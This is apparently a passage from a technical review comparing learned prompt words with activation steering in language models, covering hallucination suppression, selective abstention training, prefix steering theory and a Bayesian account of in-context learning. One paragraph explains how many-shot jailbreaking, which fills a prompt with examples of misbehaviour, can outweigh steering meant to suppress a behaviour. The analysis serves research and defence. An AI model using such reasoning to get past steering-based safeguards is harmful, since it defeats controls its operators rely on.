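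### Recasting a learner's mistakes

The second experiment is about a concept for which the ordinary word works badly. In language teaching, *recasting* means repeating a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. If a child writes "she like reading", the teacher might reply "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy reading?"

Sastre and Rosá trained a word for recasting on eight definitions written by GPT-5. They tested it on 306 short answers based on texts by Uruguayan schoolchildren learning English. Of these answers, 215 contained a mistake. In the system prompt, they asked Llama to hold a conversation, use the technique to correct mistakes and ask brief follow-up questions. People labelled every reply as a recast, an explicit correction or no correction.

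| System prompt | Mistake: recast | Mistake: explicit correction | No mistake: corrected anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to correct | 23.3% | 23.7% | 7.7% |
| Learned word, asserted | 62.3% | 26.0% | 53.8% |
| Learned word, negated | 20.5% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| "Recasting" | 16.7% | 78.1% | 70.3% |
| "Recasting", with definitions | 94.0% | 5.6% | 90.1% |

The learned word produced nearly four times as many recasts as the ordinary word in the same sentence. With the ordinary word, Llama corrected mistakes, but mostly explicitly. A learned word can therefore help when the model has not learned the existing term well. Sastre and Rosá did not test the obvious alternative, a single plain sentence such as "repeat the student's answer correctly without mentioning the mistake".

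The full definitions produced even more recasts but made the model use the technique almost everywhere. When a child correctly wrote "she's 14 years old", the model replied "She's fourteen years old" and asked no follow-up question. Over all 306 replies, the model asked a follow-up question 98.0% of the time with the learned word and 63.1% with the definitions.

Whether the learned word is better overall than the definitions depends on how these failures overlap. If a good reply only has to recast mistakes and leave correct sentences alone, 69.0% of replies were good with the definitions and 57.5% with the learned word. If it must also ask a follow-up question, the share of good replies, based on the published totals, could be anywhere from 32.0% to 63.1% with the definitions and from 55.6% to 57.5% with the learned word.

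Negating the word reduced recasting only slightly, from 23.3% to 20.5% of replies (50 to 44). Explicit correction fell much more, from 23.7% to 7.9%. The negated prompt was an instruction not to use the technique "to correct mistakes", and those ordinary words may have discouraged correction in general.

### Subtracting a hallucination vector

*Persona Vectors* by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for computing steering vectors for character traits, including a tendency to hallucinate. *Steering at the Source* by Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that Sastre and Rosá used. The method uses five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair inducing the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 answers. The vector is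 the difference in mean activations between the two groups of answers, taken over all their tokens.

To suppress hallucination, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the hallucination vector at layer 16 at every position of the response. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly the text showed the trait and how coherent it was, each from 0 to 100. Across six traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination, coherence began to fall when they subtracted more than was needed to suppress the trait. Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they added the vectors instead. For hallucination, part of this difference arises because hallucinations lower the coherence rating.

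Izawa and colleagues also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination. Hallucination may be the exception because the direction that separates invented answers from factual ones also carries some of what the model uses to recall facts. For the other traits, MMLU scores hardly changed even at strengths where the model's ordinary text had become incoherent, so a stable score is weak evidence that steering left the model unharmed.

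They attribute the damage to the residual stream, which mixes information from all earlier layers, so a vector computed there also contains much that is unrelated to the trait. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and steering just three heads preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream at the same level of a trait. *HACK* (2025) found a similar pattern with steering meant to reduce wrong answers to factual questions. Steering the residual stream greatly reduced the share of responses containing the correct answer, and steering attention heads reduced it least.

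### Training the model to abstain selectively

Vectors can also guide training. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, describe a variant in *Persona Vectors* in which fine-tuning steers the model away from unwanted traits. Their own method, CASAL, trains the model towards a wanted behaviour, which is to answer questions it knows and decline the rest. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B too. It works in four steps:

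1. The model answers each question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right, and as unknown if at least seven are wrong.
2. The vector v is the average activation on unknown questions minus the average on known ones, measured at layer 16 at the last token of the question.
3. Each question gets a target activation. For an activation a, the target is a + 4v if the question is unknown and a − 4v if it is known.
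4. Training adjusts part of that one layer until it produces activations close to the targets.

An ordinary steering vector lacks the sign used in the third step, so adding v to every question pushes the known ones towards abstention as well. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, CAA reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL but lowered accuracy on known questions from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30. The layer 30 result overstates the contrast, because that layer is close to the end of the model and both methods worked best between layers 10 and 20.

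The table gives CASAL's results on two sets of factual questions, each split into separate parts for training and testing.

| | Unknown questions without abstention | Known questions, accuracy | Known questions, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, untouched model | 50.7% | 95.8% | 7.9% |
| TriviaQA, CASAL | 32.4% | 90.1% | 11.7% |
| PopQA, untouched model | 74.4% | 91.1% | 18.2% |
| PopQA, CASAL | 23.4% | 84.3% | 19.1% |

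On PopQA, the trained model declined many more of the questions it could not answer and lost about seven points of accuracy on those it could. Its scores on MMLU, school mathematics and science questions hardly changed. The negated word did not produce this selective abstention in the same model.

Sastre and Rosá's explanation therefore needs qualifying. At least for these questions, Llama's activations before it starts answering carry information about whether its answer will be correct. Neither "Do not generate hallucinations" nor the learned word made the model use this information. Correctness may be harder to predict from activations on HotpotQA, since a model can know one of the facts a question requires but not the other.

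CASAL's success does not depend on steering vectors. LoRA adapters trained with DPO on the same sorted questions had a hallucination rate of 24.9% on unknown PopQA questions and 84.0% accuracy on known ones, nearly the same as CASAL, though CASAL needed much less data and computation. Both methods trained the model on which questions it could answer, and the learned word had no such training.

### Same model, different measures

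All the main experiments above use Llama 3.1 8B, but their hallucination figures measure different things.

| | Negated word | Persona vector | CASAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 from HotpotQA | 20 questions under 10 system prompts | TriviaQA, PopQA and others |
| Hallucination means | Wrong or unsupported answer | Rating from 0 to 100 for inventing information | No abstaining phrase in reply to an unknown question |
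| Correct answers counted | Yes | Only on MMLU | On known questions |

CASAL's measure is the most lenient. A program looks for phrases such as "do not have", and a reply that contains one doesn't count as a hallucination. In one published example, the trained model says it does not have information on a Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, and then offers a possible match with a name, dates and a royal house. That reply would pass even if all those details were wrong.

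A fair comparison would test the negated word and the subtracted vector on the same 1,000 questions with the same judge. The vector's strength can be varied, so testing it at several strengths would give a curve of the error rate among attempted answers against the share of questions attempted. The negated word gives a single point on that plot, where the model attempted 39.5% of the questions and got 55.4% of those wrong. If the curve passed below that point, the vector would be the better method at that share of questions attempted.

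### "Not" and the minus sign

Both methods appear to reverse a concept, but only subtraction reverses a vector. The learned word has the same embedding e_c whether it follows "Generate" or "Do not generate". Only the ordinary words around it differ, and the model's layers have to combine them with e_c to determine what avoiding the concept would involve. For hallucination, Llama mostly declined to answer.

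Negation therefore depends on how well a model follows instructions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test with no supporting context in which GPT-4o always followed a written instruction to abstain, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo did so only 62% of the time. One advantage of this dependence is that wording can distinguish the absence of a concept from its opposite, as Mistral's different answers to "not ~kidmode" and "anti-~kidmode" suggested.

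Subtracting a vector does not require the model to interpret a negation. It changes the activation h to h − αv, and the examples used to compute v determine what that direction represents. Subtracting a persona vector moves activations towards their average under the prompts that discourage the trait and, at higher strengths, past it. The shift is the same even when the answer would have contained no invention. Activations past the average are not guaranteed to produce more truthful answers, or even sensible ones.

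In one case, steering a model away from hallucination made it repeat itself. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, trained a linear classifier on Gemma-2-2B's activations to distinguish summary sentences supported by a news article from unsupported ones. They then steered the same model by adding the classifier's direction once at the start of each article summary it wrote.

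At a strength of +60, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and under 5% were repetitive. At −60, 35% contained hallucinations and 84% were repetitive, so at least 19% were both. The researchers also ran a similar classifier for Gemma-2-9B over a million passages of unrelated text. The lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive, with repeated phrases, quoted forum posts and formulaic religious or technical language. Repeating existing text is one way to avoid adding unsupported claims, and nothing in the classifier's training data distinguished such repetition from accurate summarizing.

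## When a vector can do the work of a word

A word in the prompt affects the answer only when later positions attend to it, while a steering vector usually changes every position the model generates. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under narrow conditions, changing a token already in the prompt can have the same effect as adding another one. The paper then tests how well steering works when it stops after the first few tokens.

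### What an added token does to an attention head

For a position with query q, an attention head gives each visible position j a weight that depends on its key k_j:

a_j = exp( q · k_j / √d_k )

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key. The head's output is the weighted average of the values v_j:

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

A new prompt token p adds a_p v_p to the top of this fraction and a_p to the bottom. Suppose the context has two tokens, each with weight 1, whose values are 0 and 1. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers keep the arithmetic short.) The head's output is 1/2. A prompt token with weight 2 and value 3 changes it to

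(1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 7/4

Now leave out the prompt token and shift the last context token instead. To get the same output, that token can contribute what it and the prompt token contributed together. Its weight becomes 1 + 2 = 3, and its value becomes the weighted average of the two values, (1 × 1 + 2 × 3) / 3 = 7/3. The output is then

(1 × 0 + 3 × 7/3) / (1 + 3) = 7/4

### The conditions for a match

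Steering cannot set the weight and the value separately. It adds one vector r to the token's residual stream h_t, and the head computes both the key and the value from the result, using the matrices W_K and W_V. Write w for the prompt token's share of the pair's weight, a_p / (a_t + a_p). The vector r then has to satisfy two equations:

W_V r = w W_V (h_p − h_t)

q · W_K r = √d_k log[ (a_t + a_p) / a_t ]

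The first equation gives the shifted token the right value. In the example, w is 2/3, so the token moves two-thirds of the way towards the prompt token, and its value rises from 1 to 7/3. The same move multiplies its weight by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, but the second equation requires a factor of 3.

To make up the difference, r needs a component along some direction z that changes the attention score (q · W_K z ≠ 0) but not the value (W_V z = 0). Zhu and Zhu prove that if such a direction exists, some r makes the steered output exactly equal to the prompted one.

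This condition is easy to meet because a head's values have far fewer entries than the residual stream. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries and a value has 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and the condition holds if any one of them affects the score.

### Why the match need not last

The vector r depends on the query q, and every later position has its own query. Suppose a later query gives the prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 2, and the two context tokens keep their weights of 1. With the prompt token present, the output is

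(1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 3 = 4/3

The shifted token's value is still 7/3, since values don't depend on the query. Even if its weight falls to the correct total of 2, the output is

(1 × 0 + 2 × 7/3) / 3 = 14/9

This is too high by 2/9. The last context token and the prompt token now have equal weight, so their average value is 2, but the shifted token has a fixed value that was right only when the prompt token had twice the weight of the context token. A single shifted token cannot match the original two for every query, because different queries can mix them in different proportions. If the shifted token's weight also stayed at 3, the output would be 7/4, and the error would almost double.

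The match still holds when the query changes under two conditions: the prompt token keeps the same weight relative to the original context token, and steering multiplies that context token's weight by the same factor as before. Each condition rules out one direction of change, so a query with 128 entries can still change freely in at least 126 dimensions.

For any other query, let ρ be its distance from the nearest query that preserves the match, and let D be the largest distance between any two of the original values. Then

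error ≤ D ( 2‖k_p − k_t‖ + ‖W_K r‖ ) ρ / ( 4√d_k )

The error also never exceeds D, so the limit grows in proportion to the distance, but it can be far above the actual error. Zhu and Zhu derive a tighter limit from the changes in attention scores. In the example above, with the shifted token at the correct total weight, even this tighter limit is 1.06, nearly five times the actual error of 0.22.

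Longer prompts are harder to imitate because each new token adds another proportion that has to stay fixed. Steering at more positions also makes imitation harder. With m prompt tokens and k steered tokens, up to m + k directions of change can break the match, so adding the same vector at ten positions may make the imitation more fragile than adding it at one.

Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The error grew as queries moved away from the set that preserves the match, and tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens. This agrees with the theorem, although the theorem omits the normalization and word-order information in the model's real attention computation.

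### One head at one layer

The theorem covers a single attention head at a single layer and holds every other state fixed. In a real model, all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so one r has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads where no single r works for both. The residual stream has two coordinates. The first head takes its value from one coordinate and its attention score from the other, and the second head does the reverse. The token to be steered and the prompt token are both at (−1, −1), and the one other context token is at (0, 0).

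With the prompt token present, both heads output about −0.42. A shift that makes one head's value more negative also makes the other head attend less to the token. Together, the two heads can reach only about −0.28, even though each could match the prompt separately. Individual heads don't always have to match the prompt exactly, since their differences can cancel when the layer combines their outputs, but this cancellation isn't guaranteed.

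Steering at one layer also changes the queries, keys and values at the next, so the theorem's assumption of fixed states no longer holds. An engineer could look for a different vector at every layer, but Zhu and Zhu do not claim that this would reproduce a prompt's effect on the whole model.

The vectors in the theorem also differ from those that people use, because they depend on a particular prompt, context and query, while a difference in means is computed once and reused. The researchers solved for a vector that brings the output of all the heads as close as possible to the prompted output, then measured its cosine similarity with a difference in means for safety. The similarity was positive at every layer tested. The researchers call the vectors "highly correlated" in the main text but, more cautiously, partially aligned in the appendix. The theorem is therefore a reason to try brief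 steering with ordinary vectors, but whether it works has to be tested experimentally.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a complex form of activation steering and distils a prompt's effect into a simpler, approximate intervention.

### Steering only the start of an answer

Prefix Steering adds an existing vector at the last token of the prompt and, in longer versions, at the first few generated tokens. The model then generates the rest of the answer without intervention. The steered positions keep affecting the answer because later tokens can still attend to them, as they would to a word.

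Zhu and Zhu tested steering at one and five positions in Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and in OLMo 3 7B and 32B. In three tasks, the model had to respond in a particular way: refuse harmful requests, answer negative text positively or answer impolite text politely. In the other two, it solved a maths problem and had to end with "The answer is" followed by the answer, either in a LaTeX box or in plain text.

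Each vector was the difference between two mean activations at the last prompt token. For the answer formats, the researchers subtracted the mean for problems without a format instruction from the mean for the same problems with one. They applied the vectors by ordinary addition and by COAST, a method that rotates an activation to a chosen angle with the vector while keeping the activation's length the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, judged whether answers showed the target behaviour. The researchers measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and by accuracy on the maths problems for the other two.

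Steering at one or five positions often kept much of the control that steering throughout gave, and it usually preserved more general ability. In OLMo 3 7B, steering at more positions on harmful requests improved safety modestly but reduced ability by more. Steering throughout gave the strongest control in some cases. Gradually reducing the steering strength, or adapting it to the input, also increased control in several settings, but did not consistently improve both control and ability.

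Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering controlled refusals and plain-text answers better. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to put mathematical answers in boxes, so a request for a box fits that tendency, while a request for plain text has to overcome it. Steering worked better for plain text even though its vector was computed from the effect of a written instruction. Unlike a prompt, steering has a strength setting that can multiply that effect.

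The comparison favours steering in one respect, because the researchers tuned the vectors but not the competing prompt. For each vector, they tried nine layers and four or five strengths or angles on 50 tuning examples, and kept the combination that gave the most control while retaining at least 80% of the unmodified model's ability. The prompt was a single fixed instruction, such as "Respond with clearly positive sentiment." Choosing from a few alternative wordings on the same 50 examples would have made the comparison more even.

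Continuous steering may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers tested ordinary addition only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation. If continuous steering is too weak at 0.1 and harmful at 1, a value in between, such as 0.3, might have given a much better balance.

Greater strength can partly replace a longer intervention. If λ is the strength at a set of positions S, the strength at a single position j that adds the same total to a head's output, as long as the attention weights stay the same, is

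β = λ × (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

If two positions receive a quarter and three-quarters of the attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength to match steering both. In OLMo 3 7B, this formula gave the lowest average error of the strengths tested when one position had to imitate 128. The formula matches the output of an attention head, but it does not identify the best strength for controlling behaviour, because copying continuous steering may also copy the damage it does.

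It is still unclear how a brief intervention has lasting effects. In one published example, steering the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then continued with a refusal. The opening word may have been enough to determine the rest. That explanation is less convincing for the format of a final answer, which comes after a long passage of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu consider two possibilities, a lasting change in the model's internal state and an effect carried by the generated text, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. One test would be to give the first generated words to an unsteered model and see whether it continues in the same way.

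### Vectors trained for four prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues' *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, which Zhu and Zhu cite as closely related, trains supervised steering vectors for a few positions in the prompt. Such a vector can influence the response only through attention, so it resembles a learned word added partway through the model.

Bao and colleagues also train the steering strength, which other researchers usually choose afterwards by generating hundreds of answers for each vector. If the strength α changes by Δα and the direction v by Δv, the vector that the model receives changes by

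(Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

Training is stable and efficient only if none of these terms explodes or vanishes in wide models. For a residual stream with n entries, the researchers derive a learning rate for α that grows with √n and one for v that shrinks as √n grows. Each model and layer still requires a search for the right settings, but those settings then work for every concept.

One experiment applied this training to different sets of positions, using ten AxBench concepts per model. This holds constant most of the factors that confuse comparisons between methods. The table gives the best concept score and the best overall score from the same search, each chosen separately.

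| Positions steered | Gemma-2-2B: concept | Overall | Gemma-2-9B: concept | Overall | Qwen2.5-32B: concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.12 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
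| First two and last two | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Steering the whole prompt produced the most of each concept but the lowest overall scores, probably because it also alters the tokens that contain the user's question. Steering only four tokens, two at each end of the prompt, gave the best overall score in every model. In the two larger models, it also produced about as much of the concept as steering the whole prompt.

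The main test used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. The next table shows results for vectors trained with a preference loss. Its last three columns give the model's accuracy on a short set of school maths problems while it was steered or prompted towards an unrelated concept, averaged over 50 concepts.

| Method | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B | AxBench, 32B | Maths, 2B | Maths, 9B | Maths, 32B |
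|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector at every position | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

On AxBench, the four-token vector scores higher than steering everywhere does in the Gemma models and higher than prompting does in Qwen. These leads are smaller than the variation of up to 0.05 that the RePS developers found between repeated runs.

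The difference in maths is far too large for such variation to explain. Steering everywhere left the models almost unable to solve the problems, while steering at four tokens preserved most of their accuracy and prompting preserved even more.

A vector added at only four positions can lose its influence in a long prompt. The maths prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, while those in the ten-concept tests averaged roughly 13 to 21. On the maths prompts, the four-position vector's overall steering score was 0.39 in the 2B model and 0.58 in the 9B model, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for steering at every position. In Qwen, the four-position vector scored higher than steering at every position, 1.08 to 0.90, but prompting scored 1.47. Steering at every position also held up best when the user told the model to avoid the concept.

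Bao and colleagues argue that a vector made for use at every position cannot simply be moved to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions for the two uses differ and the strength has to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu moved ordinary vectors to a single token with some success, but they searched for a suitable strength and steered broad behaviours such as politeness, which are easier to steer with differences in means than AxBench's specific content. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that training for particular positions is always necessary.

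A learned word has its own position in the prompt, unlike a vector fixed to the prompt's ends. It therefore doesn't have to disturb the question's tokens, and the user can place it after "not" or beside another word. Neither study includes a learned word. Training one on the same answers with the same loss would show whether passing through the early layers helps or hinders.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

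Another way to compare prompts and vectors is to measure how much each changes the probability of a behaviour, without examining the model's internal workings. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use this approach to compare steering vectors with examples placed in the prompt. They treat the model as if it were deciding between two hypotheses, that it should act out a certain persona (c) or that it should not (c′).

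Bayes' rule gives the odds of the two hypotheses after reading a context x. In logarithms, it is a sum:

log[ p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) ] = log[ p(c) / p(c′) ] + log[ p(x | c) / p(x | c′) ]

The first term on the right is the prior, the model's inclination before it reads any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples. If every example fits the persona and counts equally, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies found that each additional example has less effect, so the researchers replace N with N^s, where s is less than 1.

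Steering changes the prior in this account. If the model represents the persona as a direction in its activations, adding a vector along that direction shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to the steering strength α, whatever the context contains. The complete formula is

log-odds = b + cα + γN^s

where b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, the coefficient c measures the effect of one unit of steering, and γ measures the effect of the examples. The probability of the persona is σ(log-odds), using the same S-shaped function as the losses above. It passes 50% when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

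N* = [ −(b + cα) / γ ]^(1/s)

Take b = −6, c = 2, γ = 1 and s = 0.5 as invented values. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Examples in the prompt | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

One unit of steering always adds 2 to the log-odds. This raises the probability by less than two percentage points with no examples, but by 38 with 16 examples. A small change in either the prompt or the steering strength can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour when the model is near the crossover. The vector also moves the crossover from 36 examples to 16 at strength 1, or to 64 at strength −1.

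Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had a dataset of 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a general preference for either word would not be mistaken for the persona. The prompt contained up to 128 answered questions. They computed the steering vectors with CAA.

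They fitted the formula's four numbers to the average probability of the persona's answer, then predicted the results for steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across the five personas. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona took over. The pattern also appeared for personas the model was more inclined to adopt at the start, and for a task in which the examples reassigned the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

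The fit is strong evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds over the range tested, but weaker evidence that the model holds anything like beliefs. The formula is a logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples, and it would fit equally well if "prior" and "evidence" were only convenient names for its terms. A high correlation also does not rule out consistent errors, such as predictions that are all somewhat too high.

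Steering has a constant effect only within limits. The researchers restricted the strength to between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, because the relationship didn't hold at larger values. Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many contexts, so it can be accurate even if steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, as Braun found with other CAA vectors.

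Within those limits, the formula implies that subtracting a vector to suppress a behaviour raises the number of examples needed to bring it out. But as long as γ is positive, enough examples can outweigh any fixed subtraction. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving. An operator who knew the formula's four numbers could estimate how many examples it would take to overcome a given steering strength.

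The experiments varied the number of examples and did not test written instructions or learned words. The same questions could measure the effect of either. In the invented case above, a learned word for a persona that raised the log-odds by 4 would have the same effect as 16 examples or two units of steering.

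## What a working word or vector shows about where a concept is represented

After training the word for single-sentence answers, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms for it. The list included "absence", "no" and "lack". According to Hewitt's Columbia University post, they wanted to know whether the new word behaved like a word in general or only like a switch. They had hoped for synonyms like "short" or "concise", so they took "lack" for a negative result.

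Hewitt and colleagues then put "lack" in the learned word's place and asked for "a lack answer". Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which has no such learned word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt reports that "lack" and the learned word both produce this terse tone, but an explicit request for a single-sentence answer does not. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models similarly but seem unrelated to each other when people read them.

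The result shows that an existing English word can move Gemma towards the behaviour of the learned word. Gemma's frozen layers could therefore turn a single odd word into terse answers before the new word was trained. The result does not show that either word's embedding stores the concept of brevity. The two words may also work differently inside the model, since Hewitt and colleagues compared answers and not activations. "Lack" had a weaker effect, closing 65% of the gap in sentence count compared with 98% for the learned word.

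### Synonyms and the starting word

Hewitt and colleagues repeated this test, which they call plug-in evaluation, for all seven concepts. They replaced the learned word with each synonym from Gemma's lists. They also asked Gemma twelve open questions about each word, had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the replies into an instruction, and tested that instruction the same way.

| Concept | Starting word | Synonyms and gap closed | Written instruction |
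|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | accurate | detailed −6%, extensive 11%, lengthy 13%, prolific 4% | 39% |
| Short text | accurate | exact 36%, precise 48%, accurate 27%, identical 57% | 110% |
| Single sentence | accurate | statement 86%, declaration 51%, record 0%, text 60% | 98% |
| Use of "like" | single | solitary 2%, lone 1%, isolated 1%, single 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched 17%, unrivaled 25%, uncommon 10%, unique 17% | 100% |
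| Refusal | single | ineffective 23%, unproductive 38%, inefficient 15%, nonfunctional 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | single | small 14%, tiny 24%, little 14%, mini 14% | 127% |

Many of these are synonyms of the starting word. The word for "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these made the answers use "like" much more often. The word for short text began as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise" and "accurate". In the earlier notation, e_c = e_w + δ, the synonyms seem to come largely from the starting embedding e_w, while δ produces the trained behaviour, so a model's list of synonyms is a poor guide to what training added.

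Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap for short text, about 190 words, with no training. Part of the effect of "lack" may likewise come from putting almost any unusual word in that sentence. The sentence alone is not enough, since "record" left the number of sentences unchanged, but the table has no control that tests random words in the same place, which would show how exceptional "lack" is.

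The written instructions are better evidence that a learned word affects more than the behaviour it was trained for. They closed 83% of the gap on average. Gemma described answers given under the wrong-answer word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although the training data contained only wrong answers, not descriptions of them. However, the questions included the trained request, "Give me a ~concept answer", so Gemma may have shown the concept while describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the word for "like" this way, from the many uses of "like" in Gemma's replies.

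### A real tower and an invented one

Sastre and Rosá tested more directly what an embedding stores. They took the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower, replaced the name with a new token throughout, and trained the token's embedding in Llama 3.1 8B. They then did the same for the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo, using a 35-page article that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had written in the style of Wikipedia. In that article, the name stayed in brackets after the token so that the model could learn it. They tested both tokens with ten prompts, including these:

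| Prompt | Eiffel Tower token | Austral Tower token |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Correct | An invented builder with a plausible Uruguayan name |
| Where is it? | Correct | Correct, with invented details |
| Summarize it in one line | Correct | Right in general, but with the wrong height |
| Make a joke about it | A joke about its "angle" | Almost the same joke |
| Complete a sentence with the tower's city | Paris | New York, with Buenos Aires ranked above Montevideo |
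| It is to iron (or crystal) as what is to stone? | A cathedral | A cathedral |

The Austral Tower is a control for the Eiffel Tower. Both embeddings were trained in the same way on an article full of facts. If that training had stored the facts in the embedding, the Austral token should have produced the right builder and height, but it did not. The correct answers about the Eiffel Tower therefore probably came from Llama's frozen weights, and the token only triggered them. Sastre and Rosá also conclude that the token "selects" a representation the model already has.

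The Austral embedding held some information, because Llama's weights did not link the token to a famous tower in Montevideo before training. It captured the general idea but not the details. The evidence is informal because it comes from ten prompts and one model, and some of the prompts hardly test the tokens. For example, the model answered "a cathedral" for both towers, so that answer may not require knowing anything about either.

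A single embedding can memorize a whole text when training repeats that text with the token at its start, so the embedding had room for a few facts. The tower training went through many passages three times, with the token in a different context in each passage. An embedding's contents depend on how researchers train it, so the Austral result does not set a limit on what an embedding could contain.

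### Neighbours of the composition token

Another way to look for meaning in an embedding is to find the ordinary words closest to it. Radevski and colleagues did this for their trained tokens in Qwen3-8B and Llama 8B. Each language token was closest to the name of its language, and the cosine similarity for French was 0.44 to 0.52. Tokens for a word count were closest to numbers at the limits of the range, such as "50" and "70". The composition token's closest neighbours had similarities of only 0.09 to 0.10.

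That is only slightly more than chance. Among 150,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.07 with it. When the researchers reduced the tokens of Qwen3-14B to two dimensions, the behaviour tokens grouped by category, and the composition token lay far from all of them. They see this as evidence that the composition token learned a separate function, which is to combine behaviours.

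Both patterns follow largely from the tokens' starting points and, for the composition token, from the orthogonality penalty. The composition token's distance from other tokens may not affect how well it works, since the version that started from "and" did about as well on unseen pairs. An embedding's neighbours show where it lies at the input, but the combining happens in later layers, which this analysis does not examine.

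### From control to location

An engineer adds a steering vector at a particular layer, but the model may not represent the concept there. If adding a vector at layer 13 makes answers brief, that is evidence that the layers from 13 onwards can respond to the vector. It doesn't establish that the model represents brevity at layer 13 in that direction, because the model might never produce that direction by itself.

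The part of an activation that tracks a concept can differ from the part that can make the model express it. In a hypothetical model with two numbers per activation, the first number is 1 in texts with the concept and 0 in other texts, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in all ordinary texts, but raising it would make later layers express the concept.

| Vector | Detects the concept | Produces the concept |
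|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the difference in means | Yes | No |
| (0, 1) | No | Yes |
| (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show an extreme version of the split between detection and steering reported in AxBench, where the difference in means was best at detecting concepts but steered poorly. The last row is the most misleading because the vector (1, 1) passes both tests and looks like the model's own representation, although nothing in the model connects its two components.

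Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, described this problem for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of an activation from one run of a model into another. They argued that a patch can change the output through a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. In the example, copying along (1, 1) from a text with the concept to one without it adds (0.5, 0.5), which makes the second number 0.5, a value that no ordinary text produces.

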